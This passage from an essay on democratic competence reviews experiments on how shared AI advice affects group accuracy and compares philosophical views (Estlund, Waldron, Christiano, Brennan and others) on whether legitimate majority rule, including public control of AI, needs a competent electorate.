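| A person consults the AI and may switch | +5.5 | −5.3 |
| A person, the AI and a tiebreaker vote | +15.9 | −17.2 |

Voting with the AI was more accurate overall than consulting it because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong. But voting also made decisions depend on the AI about three times as much. A single clinic would do better with the vote, but if every clinic in a country used the same AI this way, their mistakes would coincide more than if their doctors only consulted it.

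These figures also give a rough estimate of how often people would have been right without help on the questions the AI got wrong. When wrong advice contradicted people's first choice, they kept that choice 80 percent of the time. If the one in five who switched lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, about 27 percent of people must have been right without help. The same calculation for the tiebreaker method gives about 32 percent. Most people, and therefore the majority, would probably have been wrong on these questions even without the AI. The estimate is approximate because the ten sets of decisions differ, but it suggests that AI advice harms majorities less often than the drop in individual accuracy implies.

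Reliance was higher in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants judged whether a set of twelve faces was more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed it in 32.7 percent of trials when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Working with an AI that favored one answer also made people favor that answer more. If members of a large group relied on an AI at this rate, the majority would adopt its mistakes unless members were right more than about 74 percent of the time on their own.

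An AI advisor's influence can also continue after people stop using it. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images of tissue in a simulated medical diagnosis. Those who had worked with a fictitious AI that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake also made that kind of mistake when they later worked alone. Group members who judge separately on the day of a vote may therefore still share errors they learned from an AI beforehand.

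Whether AI help makes a group's errors more alike also depends on which cases the AI gets right. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes an experiment that measured majority accuracy in cancer diagnosis. Some participants had AI help only while learning the task, others only while performing it, others at both stages, and a control group had none. Individuals in the control group were right 67.8 percent of the time and their majorities 70.5 percent. Condorcet's formula for groups of three gives 75.6 percent if errors are independent, so the participants' errors were alike even without AI.

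AI help during the task made individuals more accurate, made their remaining errors more diverse, and increased the gain from voting. The researchers' score for common errors was 47 in the control group, 26 with help during the task and 21 with help at both stages. The shared advice probably made errors less alike because people tend to misread the same difficult images. If the AI reads those images correctly, it removes the mistakes people share and leaves the scattered ones, which a vote can correct. An AI that misread the same images would not have this effect.

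AI help only during learning raised individual accuracy to 71.0 percent and majority accuracy to 73.3 percent, but the majority fell further short of the accuracy that independent errors would have produced (by 6.4 points, compared with 5.1 in the control group). The common-error score still fell, to 41, so it probably reflects how many mistakes people make as well as how much those mistakes overlap. Majority accuracy is therefore the better measure, and by that measure the group that learned with AI did better than the control group, although its errors were slightly more dependent.

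None of these experiments involved voters, but they allow a rough estimate of how much an electorate might rely on AI. Suppose 8 percent of voters consult AI on a question, and a third of those it contradicts adopt its answer, as in the experiment with faces. The reliance rate across the electorate is then below 3 percent. If 40 percent consult it, the rate is about 13 percent. Assuming that the systems people consult make the same mistakes, those mistakes would decide the result at either rate if voters are right only 51 percent of the time on their own, but at neither rate if they are right 60 percent of the time.

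### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Spiro looked for shared errors outside the laboratory, in Metaculus forecasts on 179 yes-or-no questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 1, 2022 with its first after February 1, 2023, and checked whether the crowd had moved toward the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

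The crowd had moved slightly toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But both could have been approaching the correct answer, the crowd because news had arrived and the models because they are better than guessing. After Spiro controlled for movement toward the actual outcome, the crowd had moved only 2.3 percent of the distance toward the models' forecasts, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.3 percent).

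This result does not rule out an influence from AI. With 179 questions, the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured, and Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would be needed. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. The crowd's average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three models, so forecasters had little reason to defer to AI. Metaculus also takes the median of their forecasts, which hardly moves if a minority copies a chatbot.

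The timing is a more serious limitation. Spiro took the second forecast about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people could have made a habit of consulting it and none of the three models in the comparison existed. The test could detect an influence only if the first version of ChatGPT had biases similar to theirs and forecasters were already following it. The test is therefore weak evidence about forecasters in 2026, who have much better models.

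Spiro also found that the variance of the crowd's forecasts did not change. But this variance measures how much the crowd's forecast differed from one question to another, not how much forecasters disagreed about the same question, so it cannot show whether their opinions became more alike.

Spiro also compared people's and models' errors by topic. Before ChatGPT, both overestimated how often events would happen in some topics more than others, and the pattern across five topics was similar (a correlation of 0.87). The two biases were almost identical for technology questions. The resemblance disappeared afterward, but the later period had only 60 questions, so chance could easily explain the change. Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training text.

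If that is right, AI may confirm old shared errors more than it creates new ones. A forecaster with a common bias might correct it after talking to a colleague who disagrees. If she consulted a chatbot with the same bias instead, it would agree with her, and she would lose that chance to change her mind. Her answer would be the same as before, so comparing her answers before and after using AI would not detect any influence.

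### The missing experiment

Experiments have shown that AI can shift many people's opinions in the direction its designers choose, and that people given the same wrong advice make more of the same mistakes on small tasks. But there is no good evidence on whether ordinary chatbot use has made voters' errors more alike.

Few experiments measure how accurate groups are with AI help. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to choose the best of several candidates when each member knew only part of the relevant information. An AI that facilitated the whole group's discussion was best at bringing out what members knew about the right candidate. An AI that helped members individually was better at turning partial knowledge into the right choice. In both cases the AI guided discussion without giving its own answer, so the experiment does not show what happens when everyone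 consults the same advisor.

A direct test would randomly assign people to four groups that answer the same questions:

- people who answer alone
- people who all consult the same AI system
- people who each consult one of several systems, chosen at random
- people who write down their own answer before consulting the shared system.

Researchers would need questions that are relevant to politics and have correct answers, such as whether violent crime rose last year, or forecasts that events will soon settle. They would have to draw these at random from what people debate, because using only questions known to mislead people, or only easy ones, would not show how often AI helps or harms a majority. They would record each person's accuracy and whether the majority in each group was right on each question. The first answers in the last group would also show the reliance rate.

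The number of questions matters more than the number of participants, because each question gives only one majority decision per group. If the shared AI corrected a wrong majority on 10 percent of questions and made a right majority wrong on 5 percent, detecting that difference with 80 percent power would take about 470 questions, however many people answered each one. The experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 participants but only six questions.

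It would also be hard to stop the people who answer alone from using AI, since most of them have a chatbot on their phones. Researchers could supervise the sessions, as universities do for exams, but participants might already have formed their opinions with AI's help.

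## Whether legitimate rule needs competent decisions

Knowing how often a majority is right would not settle whether the people who lose a vote have to accept the result. In Estlund's terms, a government has *authority* if its commands give people a moral duty to obey, and *legitimacy* if it may issue and enforce those commands because of the process that produced them. A tax law has authority if people ought to pay, and legitimacy if officials may jail those who refuse. Philosophers disagree about whether either requires competent voters.

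The disagreement is clearest when a vote is fair but the voters judge badly. Suppose forty towns on one river each voted on whether the water would rise above their flood wall within twenty years, and built a higher wall only if most people said yes. Thirty towns were wrong. Some flooded, and others paid for a wall they did not need. If the towns had decided by coin toss, that many would have been wrong only about once in a thousand tries. Residents seem to have judged by how recently the river last flooded, which is a poor guide.

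A forty-first town, much like the others, votes on the same question. Every adult can vote, anyone can speak at the public meetings, and officials count the votes honestly. The majority votes no. Judging by the other towns, that answer has about a 25 percent chance of being right, and residents who live by the river want to know whether they have to accept it.

### Majority rule without a correct answer

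*Proceduralists* think the majority's right to decide comes from the fairness of the vote, whatever its accuracy. In *Five to Four*, Waldron (2014) considers the three usual defenses of majority decision, that it is efficient, that it finds the best option, and that it respects political equality, and tests them on courts. In 2010 the US Supreme Court struck down part of a campaign finance law by five votes to four, although the House of Representatives had passed it by 240 to 189 and the Senate by 60 to 40.

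Waldron doubts that efficiency, accuracy or equality explains why judges settle cases by counting votes. Other procedures are efficient too. The argument from accuracy is weak for bare majorities, as jury theorems confirm. If nine judges are each independently right with probability 0.6, a five-to-four majority is also right with probability 0.6, no better than one judge. The argument from equality is hard to apply to unelected judges, but it suits citizens and their representatives. In a 2006 article against judicial review, Waldron argued that majority decision is neutral between the options and gives each person's opinion the most weight it can have if all opinions count equally.

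The mathematician Kenneth May had given a formal case for majority rule in 1952. He proved that when there are two options, simple majority voting is the only rule that always produces a result (a win for one option or a tie) and meets three conditions:

- *Anonymity*: the rule treats all voters alike, so it does not matter who cast which vote.
- *Neutrality*: the rule treats both options alike, so if everyone switched sides, the result would switch too.
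- *Positive responsiveness*: if an option is tied or winning and one voter moves toward it, that option wins.

A vote among five people shows how the proof works. Suppose two vote for a wall, two vote against it and one abstains. If all four voters switched sides, there would still be two votes each way. By anonymity the result must stay the same, and by neutrality it must reverse, so it must be a tie. If the fifth person now votes for the wall, it wins three to two by positive responsiveness. If an opponent then changes her mind, the wall still wins. The same steps work for any number of voters, so the side with more votes always wins.

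May's proof does not assume that there is a correct answer, and it holds however bad the voters' judgment is. Requiring a two-thirds majority for a new wall would violate neutrality, because it favors keeping the old one. Giving engineers extra votes would violate anonymity. If the public does worse than chance, doing the opposite of what it votes for would be more accurate, but this would violate positive responsiveness, because each vote for the wall would count against it.

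May's theorem leaves open why anyone should want a rule with these properties. It also takes the list of voters as given, so a rule that let only engineers vote could meet all three conditions among them. A proceduralist needs a further argument for including everyone.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* that laws must treat people as equals in ways they can see. As *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* (2020) summarizes his reasoning, citizens have to shape a common world although they disagree and have limited understanding, so justice has to take a form that everyone can recognize. An equal say meets this requirement. A citizen who thinks a new law is unjust can still see that her vote counted as much as anyone else's.

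The same principle limits what a majority may do. Christiano explains in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that the principle supports liberal rights and an economic minimum as well as democracy. A majority that takes the vote away from a minority violates the equality that gave the majority its authority.

In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) rejects several familiar defenses of democracy, including that it gives people what they want, makes them self-governing and offers them worthwhile civic activity. He thinks democracy matters because it is part of a society in which people relate to one another as social equals. On this view, if an engineer ruled a town, the residents would be her subordinates even if she always made the right decisions about its river.

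On these views, the town's vote binds the people by the river. They can campaign for another vote, but they may not take money from the town's treasury to build the wall. Christiano's limits probably don't help them, since their neighbors misjudged the river without denying anyone equal standing. They would have a stronger case under those limits if the majority had expected a flood and refused to pay because only poor people lived by the river.

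### Why not toss a coin?

Estlund objects to proceduralism on the ground that a coin toss is also fair. Nobody can change its outcome, so everyone has an equal chance of doing so. It also costs much less than a vote, which requires campaigns, debates and polling stations. Since almost nobody would accept government by coin toss, Estlund concludes that people want more from democracy than fairness. He suggests that they want it to take account of citizens' views because they expect those views to be a better guide than a coin toss.

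A proceduralist can reply that a coin flip treats voters alike and options alike but gives nobody a say, so it fails May's third condition, which requires the result to respond to what voters think. People may want their opinions to count even when those opinions are no better than chance, just as a patient wants to choose her own treatment even if her doctor would choose better. But the patient's choice mainly affects her, whereas a vote also binds those who voted the other way.

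The forty-first town makes the objection harder to answer. Usually the coin is fair but less accurate than the vote, so a proceduralist can agree that the vote is better without saying why. In this town, the vote would be right only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for the coin. A proceduralist who still prefers the vote must hold that having a say is worth a greater risk of flooding. That position is coherent but becomes less attractive as the possible damage grows.

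In a separate paper, Estlund makes the related argument that theories based on a claim against being ruled by others must still consider how well different governments decide. He compares the claim against being ruled to a right against *paternalism*, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Proceduralists cannot dismiss rule by experts just because accuracy plays no part in their own argument.

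### Epistemic proceduralism

Estlund's own theory, *epistemic proceduralism*, combines fairness with some accuracy. A law binds people because of the procedure that produced it, which has this force partly because it tends to make correct decisions. The procedure must do better than a random choice, and it must be the best, or nearly the best, of those acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. Estlund does not fully define "qualified", but he excludes, for example, people who think their own race has a right to rule the others.

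Estlund models democratic authority on a criminal trial. If a jury acquits a man after a proper trial, his neighbors may not punish him, even if he is guilty. If it convicts him, the jailer may not let him out, even if she believes he is innocent. But if the jury had tossed a coin, it's hard to see why the neighbors or the jailer should respect its verdict. Similarly, Estlund thinks a citizen should pay a somewhat unjust tax if a well-functioning democracy passed it after open debate, although a law can be so unjust that nobody has to obey it.

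The citizen doesn't have to believe that the tax is just. Estlund contrasts this with Rousseau, who thought that someone who loses a properly conducted vote should conclude that she was mistaken. Estlund imagines a deck of 1,000 cards with a moral claim on each, 999 of them true. Someone draws the claim that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. Estlund thinks she could accept that the claim is almost certainly true and still not be ready to make that judgment herself, though he admits that this is puzzling. If he is right, then even if a jury theorem showed that a majority was nearly infallible, its vote would not settle what a dissenter should think about a moral question. The example has little force for factual questions, since someone who drew a card about the height of the river should simply believe it.

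Most people never agreed to be governed, so Estlund also has to explain why they owe obedience. He argues that refusing to consent has no effect if the refusal is wrong. Suppose a man has helped his neighbor many times and now asks her to help him clean out his garage under his direction. If it would be wrong of her to refuse, she has to follow his directions whether or not she agrees. In the same way, people would be wrong to reject a government that decides reasonably well by a method that all qualified people could accept.

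Estlund accepts that political experts exist, but on this theory expertise alone does not give them a right to rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Political experts rarely have everyone's consent, so they need a justification that all qualified people could accept, and qualified people disagree about who the experts are. If those with the true religion had a right to rule, for example, an atheist would have to obey them without being able to tell that they were the right people.

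A defender of expert rule can object that qualified people also disagree about whether everyone should have an equal vote. Estlund replies that unequal votes need a special justification because, unlike equal votes, they put some citizens under the rule of others. Equal votes are therefore the default unless someone can justify unequal ones to all qualified points of view. In this reply, Estlund relies most on the idea that Kolodny and Christiano start from.

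It is unclear whether the forty-first town's flood vote binds under Estlund's theory, because it is unclear which procedure has to do better than chance. If the test applies to the town's democracy as a whole, which may decide well about schools, roads and taxes, the flood vote is a mistake that still binds. If the test applies to votes about flood walls, the procedure fails. Estlund writes about the "general run of laws", which suggests the first reading. But a resident by the river could say that any reasonable person would accept the evidence from the other forty towns, and that she would not be wrong to refuse consent to this use of the vote.

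The philosopher David Enoch has argued that epistemic proceduralism is basically consequentialist, meaning that it justifies governments by their results. Estlund replied in 2009. Two features of the theory count against Enoch's description. An incorrect law can still bind, and a highly accurate government can lack authority because qualified people could reject it.

### A right to competent decisions

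The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks Estlund asks too little of voters. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan 2011) describes three juries that convict a defendant. One paid no attention to the trial, another relied on strange conspiracy theories, and the third convicted him because he is a Muslim. Brennan thinks that none of these verdicts binds the defendant, and that a government may not enforce them if it knows how the juries decided.

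Brennan derives the *competence principle* from such cases. Under this principle, it is unjust to use force to deprive people of life, liberty or property, or to change their prospects significantly, if an incompetent or morally unreasonable group made the decision to do so, or if a competent group made it incompetently. Governments make high-stakes decisions that people cannot escape, so he applies the principle to police officers, judges, ministers and voters.

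Brennan uses "competence" to mean paying attention, reasoning from the evidence and being morally reasonable, whereas in jury theorems it means being likely to be right. On his view, a careful jury that makes a mistake still has authority. He also judges each decision separately, so a defendant whose jury was careless does not have to accept the verdict, even if the same jurors were careful in other trials. This rules out the reading of Estlund on which a generally good democracy can excuse a bad flood vote.

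Brennan concludes that countries should replace universal suffrage with a moderate form of epistocracy. Citizens would have to pass an exam on basic social science and the candidates to vote, much as drivers have to pass a test. He thinks this avoids Estlund's question about who made the experts boss, because the exam would only keep power from people who know too little, not give anyone power for being an expert.

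According to Landa and Pevnick (2019), the two standard objections are that citizens will reasonably disagree about who is competent, and that a competent group may have biases that make its decisions worse. Brennan accepts for the sake of argument that no exam could satisfy everyone, but he points out that voting ages have the same defect, since some seventeen-year-olds know more than many adults. He considers a voting age a minor injustice and enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries a serious one. He thinks an exam is a lesser injustice than universal suffrage because it resembles a voting age, while universal suffrage resembles enforcing those verdicts.

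Brennan compares a voter exam to the voting age, but almost every child eventually reaches that age, whereas some adults would fail the exam all their lives. He replies that nearly anyone could pass with enough effort. However, the effort needed is much greater for someone who left school early and works two jobs.

Estlund developed the objection about bias in response to John Stuart Mill, who wanted to give educated people extra votes. Estlund grants that education improves political judgment, but the educated may also share features that do more harm than their education does good. If most of them belong to one race or class, officials could correct for that by choosing a representative sample of them, but not for a bias that nobody had noticed or knew how to measure. Southern states once used literacy tests that kept poor black citizens from voting, and Estlund argues that this deprived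 politics of an important perspective on injustice.

Jury theorems show how a shared bias could make an electorate decide worse even if every voter in it knew more. For example, people who pass a voting exam might be better judges on average, but a shared interest might mislead them more often than other things mislead the whole public.

| | Competence in ordinary cases | Competence in misleading cases | Share of misleading cases | Average competence | Accuracy of a very large group |
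|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who pass | 0.80 | 0.30 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Whole public | 0.55 | 0.45 | 20% | 0.53 | 0.80 |

An exam could measure the difference in average competence, but not how often a group's shared interests mislead it. *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy* argues that Estlund's objection also counts against democracy, since the whole public may share harmful biases, and that this should make people skeptical of arguments that democracy decides well. Estlund's objection therefore shows only that nobody can rule out that a selected group would do worse, not that universal suffrage is more accurate. That is enough for him because he puts the burden of proof on those who favor unequal votes.

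Brennan's argument is also weak where it moves from requiring a competent electorate to requiring competent individual voters. A majority vote in a large group can be very accurate even if each member is barely better than chance, or if most members guess at random and a few informed voters tip the result. Brennan answers that most democratic theorists doubt that such models fit real elections. His case for excluding individuals therefore depends on the jury theorem's conditions failing. The evidence that they fail, such as Caplan's survey, is mixed.

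Brennan also admits that the party in power could write the exam to exclude its opponents, and that he does not know whether the results would be better. He suggests trying it first in one relatively uncorrupt American state, such as New Hampshire.

Brennan's verdict on the forty-first town depends on how the residents reached their answer. If they ignored the river measurements and relied on memories of the last flood, the town has no right to enforce the result. If they studied the best measurements available and those were misleading, their vote is competent in his sense, although they were probably wrong. A poor record is strong evidence of bad reasoning, but it isn't proof. His exam wouldn't help much either, because people who know economics and can name the candidates may misjudge a river just as their neighbors do.

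### Accuracy as a reason for democracy

Brennan appeals to the accuracy of decisions to argue against universal suffrage. Landemore appeals to it to argue in favor, as do Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann in their 2018 book *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls jury theorems the "technical core" of such arguments. How much the arguments need the theorems depends on the claim being defended.

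Landemore's case has two stages, discussion and voting. The discussion stage relies mainly on Hong and Page's work, so a failure of the jury theorem would not affect it, though that work has the weaknesses described earlier. The voting stage needs the jury theorem as a reason to think that many votes are better than a few. Goodin and Spiekermann depend on the theorem more, because their main question is when a majority of voters can find the truth.

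Both cases need only the claim that larger groups do better than smaller ones, which can hold even when voters share evidence. They don't need Condorcet's claim that very large groups are almost certain to be right. But showing that larger groups do better than smaller ones isn't enough for a comparison with expert rule, because adding less competent people to a group of experts can make it less accurate.

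Some arguments that democracy produces good results do not use jury theorems. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no functioning democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a major famine, because its leaders have to face reporters and elections. Voters only have to notice that people are starving and blame the government, without knowing which relief plan is best. Arguments of this kind support elections and a free press, but give little support to deciding difficult questions by referendum.

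If accuracy were the only reason for democracy, the forty-first town would have no reason to follow its vote, because hydrologists with a good record, or even a coin toss, would be more likely to get the answer right. Landemore argues that nobody can predict a country's future problems, which is a good reason to give everyone a vote in general. That reason is weaker here, because the town knows what the problem is and how badly similar towns have judged it. An epistemic democrat who thinks the vote is still binding needs a second reason, such as Christiano's principle of public equality.

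### Voting to let someone else decide

The town could instead vote on who should answer the question. Residents who misjudge the river may still be able to recognize that hydrologists have judged it better, much as Condorcet hoped poorly informed voters could recognize good representatives. The hydrologists would estimate the chance of a flood, and the town would decide whether the protection was worth the cost.

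This arrangement answers Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss, since the town appointed the hydrologists and can dismiss them. Estlund doesn't require equal power in every decision, and he mentions that legislators, judges and appointed officials already have more power than other citizens. Christiano and Kolodny could also accept the arrangement if everyone had an equal vote on the appointment and the hydrologists had no power beyond their task. Brennan would ask whether the residents had compared the hydrologists' record with their own before they voted.

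The views disagree again if the town sees the record of the other forty towns and still refuses to ask anyone. Christiano and Kolodny would say that the people by the river have lost a fair vote and should keep trying to persuade their neighbors. Brennan would say that a majority that ignores such evidence has no right to impose its decision on them. But someone would have to overrule the majority on their behalf, and she would need to show the town why she should be the one to do it.

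## Whether collective control of AI needs a competent public

Forty earlier votes gave the town on the river some idea of how likely its own vote was to be right. A country that votes on AI has no such record, so anyone who doubts that it can decide well has to argue from what people know. The argument goes like this:

1. The public controls AI only if what AI systems do follows from what the public decides.
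2. A decision has its intended effect only if the beliefs behind it are mostly right.
3. The public's beliefs about AI are often wrong.
4. So even a fair vote may leave the public in charge in name only.

The conclusion depends on what "follows from" means. A driver with a wrong map controls how her car turns but not where she ends up. Similarly, a vote can change what AI companies do without bringing about what the voters wanted.

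### Three questions about one vote

Suppose a country votes for the one-year halt to AI training from the earlier example because voters fear attacks on the power grid. Asking whether the public is in control could mean asking any of three questions.

| Question | In the example | What a "yes" requires |
|---|---|---|
| Whose decision counts? | Do developers stop training because the public voted for it? | A fair vote, and officials who can enforce it |
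| Does the decision achieve what voters intended? | Does the halt make attacks on the grid less likely? | Correct beliefs about what a halt would do, held by voters or by people acting for them |
| Is the result good? | Is the added safety worth a year's delay in other uses of AI? | Correct beliefs about effects, and aims worth having |

Procedure and power determine whose decision counts. If developers ignore a halt that the public voted for, the public has lost control, even if every voter is an engineer. Competence affects whether the halt works and whether its results are good. It doesn't guarantee good results, though, because a country could foresee every effect of a policy and still choose one that shifts the danger onto its neighbors.

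A small calculation shows when a public is in charge in name only. Suppose voters want either more safety or faster progress, and each of two policies serves one of these aims. Let q be the probability that the majority picks the policy that serves its aim. A public that wants safety gets it with probability q, while a public that wants speed gets safety by mistake with probability 1 − q. The difference between the two is

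q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

This number measures how much the outcome depends on what the public wants. It is 0.6 at q = 0.8 and zero at q = 0.5, where the public would have gotten safety just as often if it had wanted speed. The vote then still decides which law passes, but it doesn't affect whether people get what they wanted from it. When q is below 0.5, the number is negative and the public tends to get the opposite of what it wants.

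The argument therefore requires evidence that majorities do little better than a coin toss at choosing between the policies on offer, not just evidence that people are often wrong about AI.

### Which beliefs matter

A voter can be wrong about AI without voting badly. Someone who thinks that chatbots look up their answers in a database might support a law that makes them cite sources, and her mistake would not make the law less useful. But the same mistake could lead her to support a law ordering companies to delete false entries from the database. That law would fail, because a chatbot's answers do not come from a list of entries that someone could correct.

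Voters also need to know less to judge some laws than to judge others. If developers have to pay for the damage their systems cause, voters don't need to know which safety measures work best, because developers have a reason to find out. This works less well for damage so large that no company could pay for it.

A voter needs a *conditional forecast*, a judgment of what would happen if a law passed compared with what would happen if it didn't. General knowledge about AI helps voters make such forecasts but can't replace them.

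### What the public knows

Surveys mostly measure general knowledge. YouGov (2026) found that in April 2026, 34 percent of Americans knew what "LLM" stands for (large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots). Among daily AI users, 41 percent knew. Age made a bigger difference, with 60 percent of Generation Z and 18 percent of Baby Boomers answering correctly.

When voters judge a law, it matters more whether they know that chatbots sometimes make things up, which researchers call hallucination, than whether they know the abbreviation. Punya Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026) describes a survey in which 49 percent of AI users and 52 percent of non-users knew that chatbots can make things up. Few people in the survey understood that chatbots produce answers from statistical patterns, and the belief that they look answers up in a database was persistent. Using AI seems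 to teach people little about how it works.

People also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked adults which technology they thought of first, and 29 percent named chatbots, while 8 percent named robots or science fiction (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Voters who picture a chatbot may answer a ballot question about AI without considering software that screens job applicants or guides weapons.

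Beliefs about the pace of progress bear more directly on policy, because people who expect little change will see less need for new rules. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, regularly asks experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* the same questions about AI. Superforecasters are people whose earlier predictions were very accurate. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey used a measure from METR, which tests AI systems. The measure is the length of the software tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that a system can complete with 80 percent success.

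| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when systems manage 8-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

These are all median forecasts. The best system managed tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for the whole year and only 18 minutes below the experts' forecast.

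Opinions about AI's importance changed similarly. FRI had panelists rate how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Over nine months, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

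This evidence supports the premise that the public is often wrong about AI, but it doesn't show that majorities choose the wrong policies. Voters who know nothing do little harm if their errors cancel out. Errors about the pace of progress don't cancel out, since most people seem to underestimate it. Still, the public isn't complacent, since majorities also told Pew that AI is advancing too quickly. Someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still vote for the rules that a better forecaster would want.

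### How experts have done

Experts have underestimated progress too. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel how well the best system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years early. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is probably underestimating progress substantially. A reader cautioned in a comment on the post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

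The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts from an older tournament with outcomes on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Subject experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress. The experts' shared error is a reason to doubt their forecasts, but not to prefer the public's.

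Consulting different kinds of expert may not help much. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, and people who work in industry or policy. Individual experts do disagree, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. But forecasts that differ widely can still all be too low.

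It is less clear how general this bias is. Results on most AI benchmarks depend on the overall pace of progress, so ten forecasts that are too low may amount to one mistake counted ten times. Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in a survey for 2025 were close on most benchmarks, though about 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. One forecaster, reviewing their own 2025 predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

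All of these tests score forecasts of what AI will do, not of what a law about AI would change. An expert who underestimates how well AI will do on a benchmark may still know whether a licensing rule would work. Lawmakers can also write laws that depend less on forecasts. If a law requires safety tests from 2030 because experts expect dangerous systems by then, it may come too late if those systems arrive sooner. Lawmakers could instead require the tests once a system reaches a certain score, which would work whenever that happened, provided the score measures the danger.

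### Aims for the public, means for experts

Voters may not need to know which policies work if they can say what they want and have experts choose the policies. In the calculation above, suppose the majority picks the right policy with probability 0.55 and experts do so with probability 0.8. The outcome's dependence on the public's wishes is then 0.10 if the public decides alone and 0.60 if it sets the aim and experts choose the policy.

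Experts may have aims of their own. If they pursue the public's aim only 70 percent of the time and the opposite aim otherwise, the figure is (2 × 0.7 − 1) × 0.6 = 0.24. That is still more than twice what the public achieves alone, and delegation is worthwhile as long as experts follow the public's aim more than about 58 percent of the time. For delegation to work, voters have to judge whom to trust, which may be easier than judging AI policy but is not easy. Many Americans trust neither the government nor companies, the two obvious candidates. *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in Pew's survey of 5,119 adults, 67 percent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 percent distrusted companies.

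The distinction between aims and means can also be abused. Publix, a journalism center in Berlin, warns that companies may present decisions about values as purely technical ones. For example, how much risk to accept from a new model is a question about values, but a company could settle it by choosing the pass mark for a safety test.

One experiment shows how the division of labor can work. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. The public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. Researchers trained one model on each set, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on a standard test and did about equally well at language and math. The participants did not need to know how training works, but they depended on the researchers to decide which similar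 statements to merge and how to turn them into training instructions. People can judge from everyday life how a chatbot should behave, so the experiment is weaker evidence about questions such as when a model is too dangerous to release.

### The debate on democratizing AI

Writers who want to "democratize AI" often mean different things. In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues distinguished four meanings: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, sharing its profits widely, and giving people a say in how it is governed. Only the last raises the question of a competent electorate. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* makes the related point that wider access to AI is no substitute for a fair and equal way of making collective decisions. For example, a company could give everyone a free chatbot and share its profits while still making every decision itself.

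In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against involving more people in more decisions about AI. In his view, such participation meets no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that create injustice, leads to moral oversights of its own, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the agencies and officials who already govern AI more democratic.

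Only one of his five objections, the one about oversights, concerns how well the public would judge. The others would apply even if everyone understood AI perfectly. His alternative is also a form of public control, in which citizens elect and supervise the people who decide. So someone can accept all his objections and still think the public should have the last word on AI.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to eight skeptical arguments that they consider initially plausible but mistaken. They accept that democratizing AI may have drawbacks, but ask skeptics not to dismiss it too early and for bad reasons.

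*To democratize or not to democratize AI?* adds that communities have local knowledge that developers lack, but calls for care in defining who takes part and what they decide. This matters for the argument from public ignorance because competence depends on the question. A tenant whose benefits were wrongly cut off by a computer program may know nothing about machine learning, but she knows more than the program's designers about which mistakes it makes in her neighborhood. In a vote on whether to keep the program, she and her neighbors could be the competent voters.

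### Judging by results

Voters could also judge a rule by its results instead of predicting whether it will work, and vote out the people who made it if it fails, as they can after a famine. This works only if they can see the result, trace it to the right cause, and still have time to change course.

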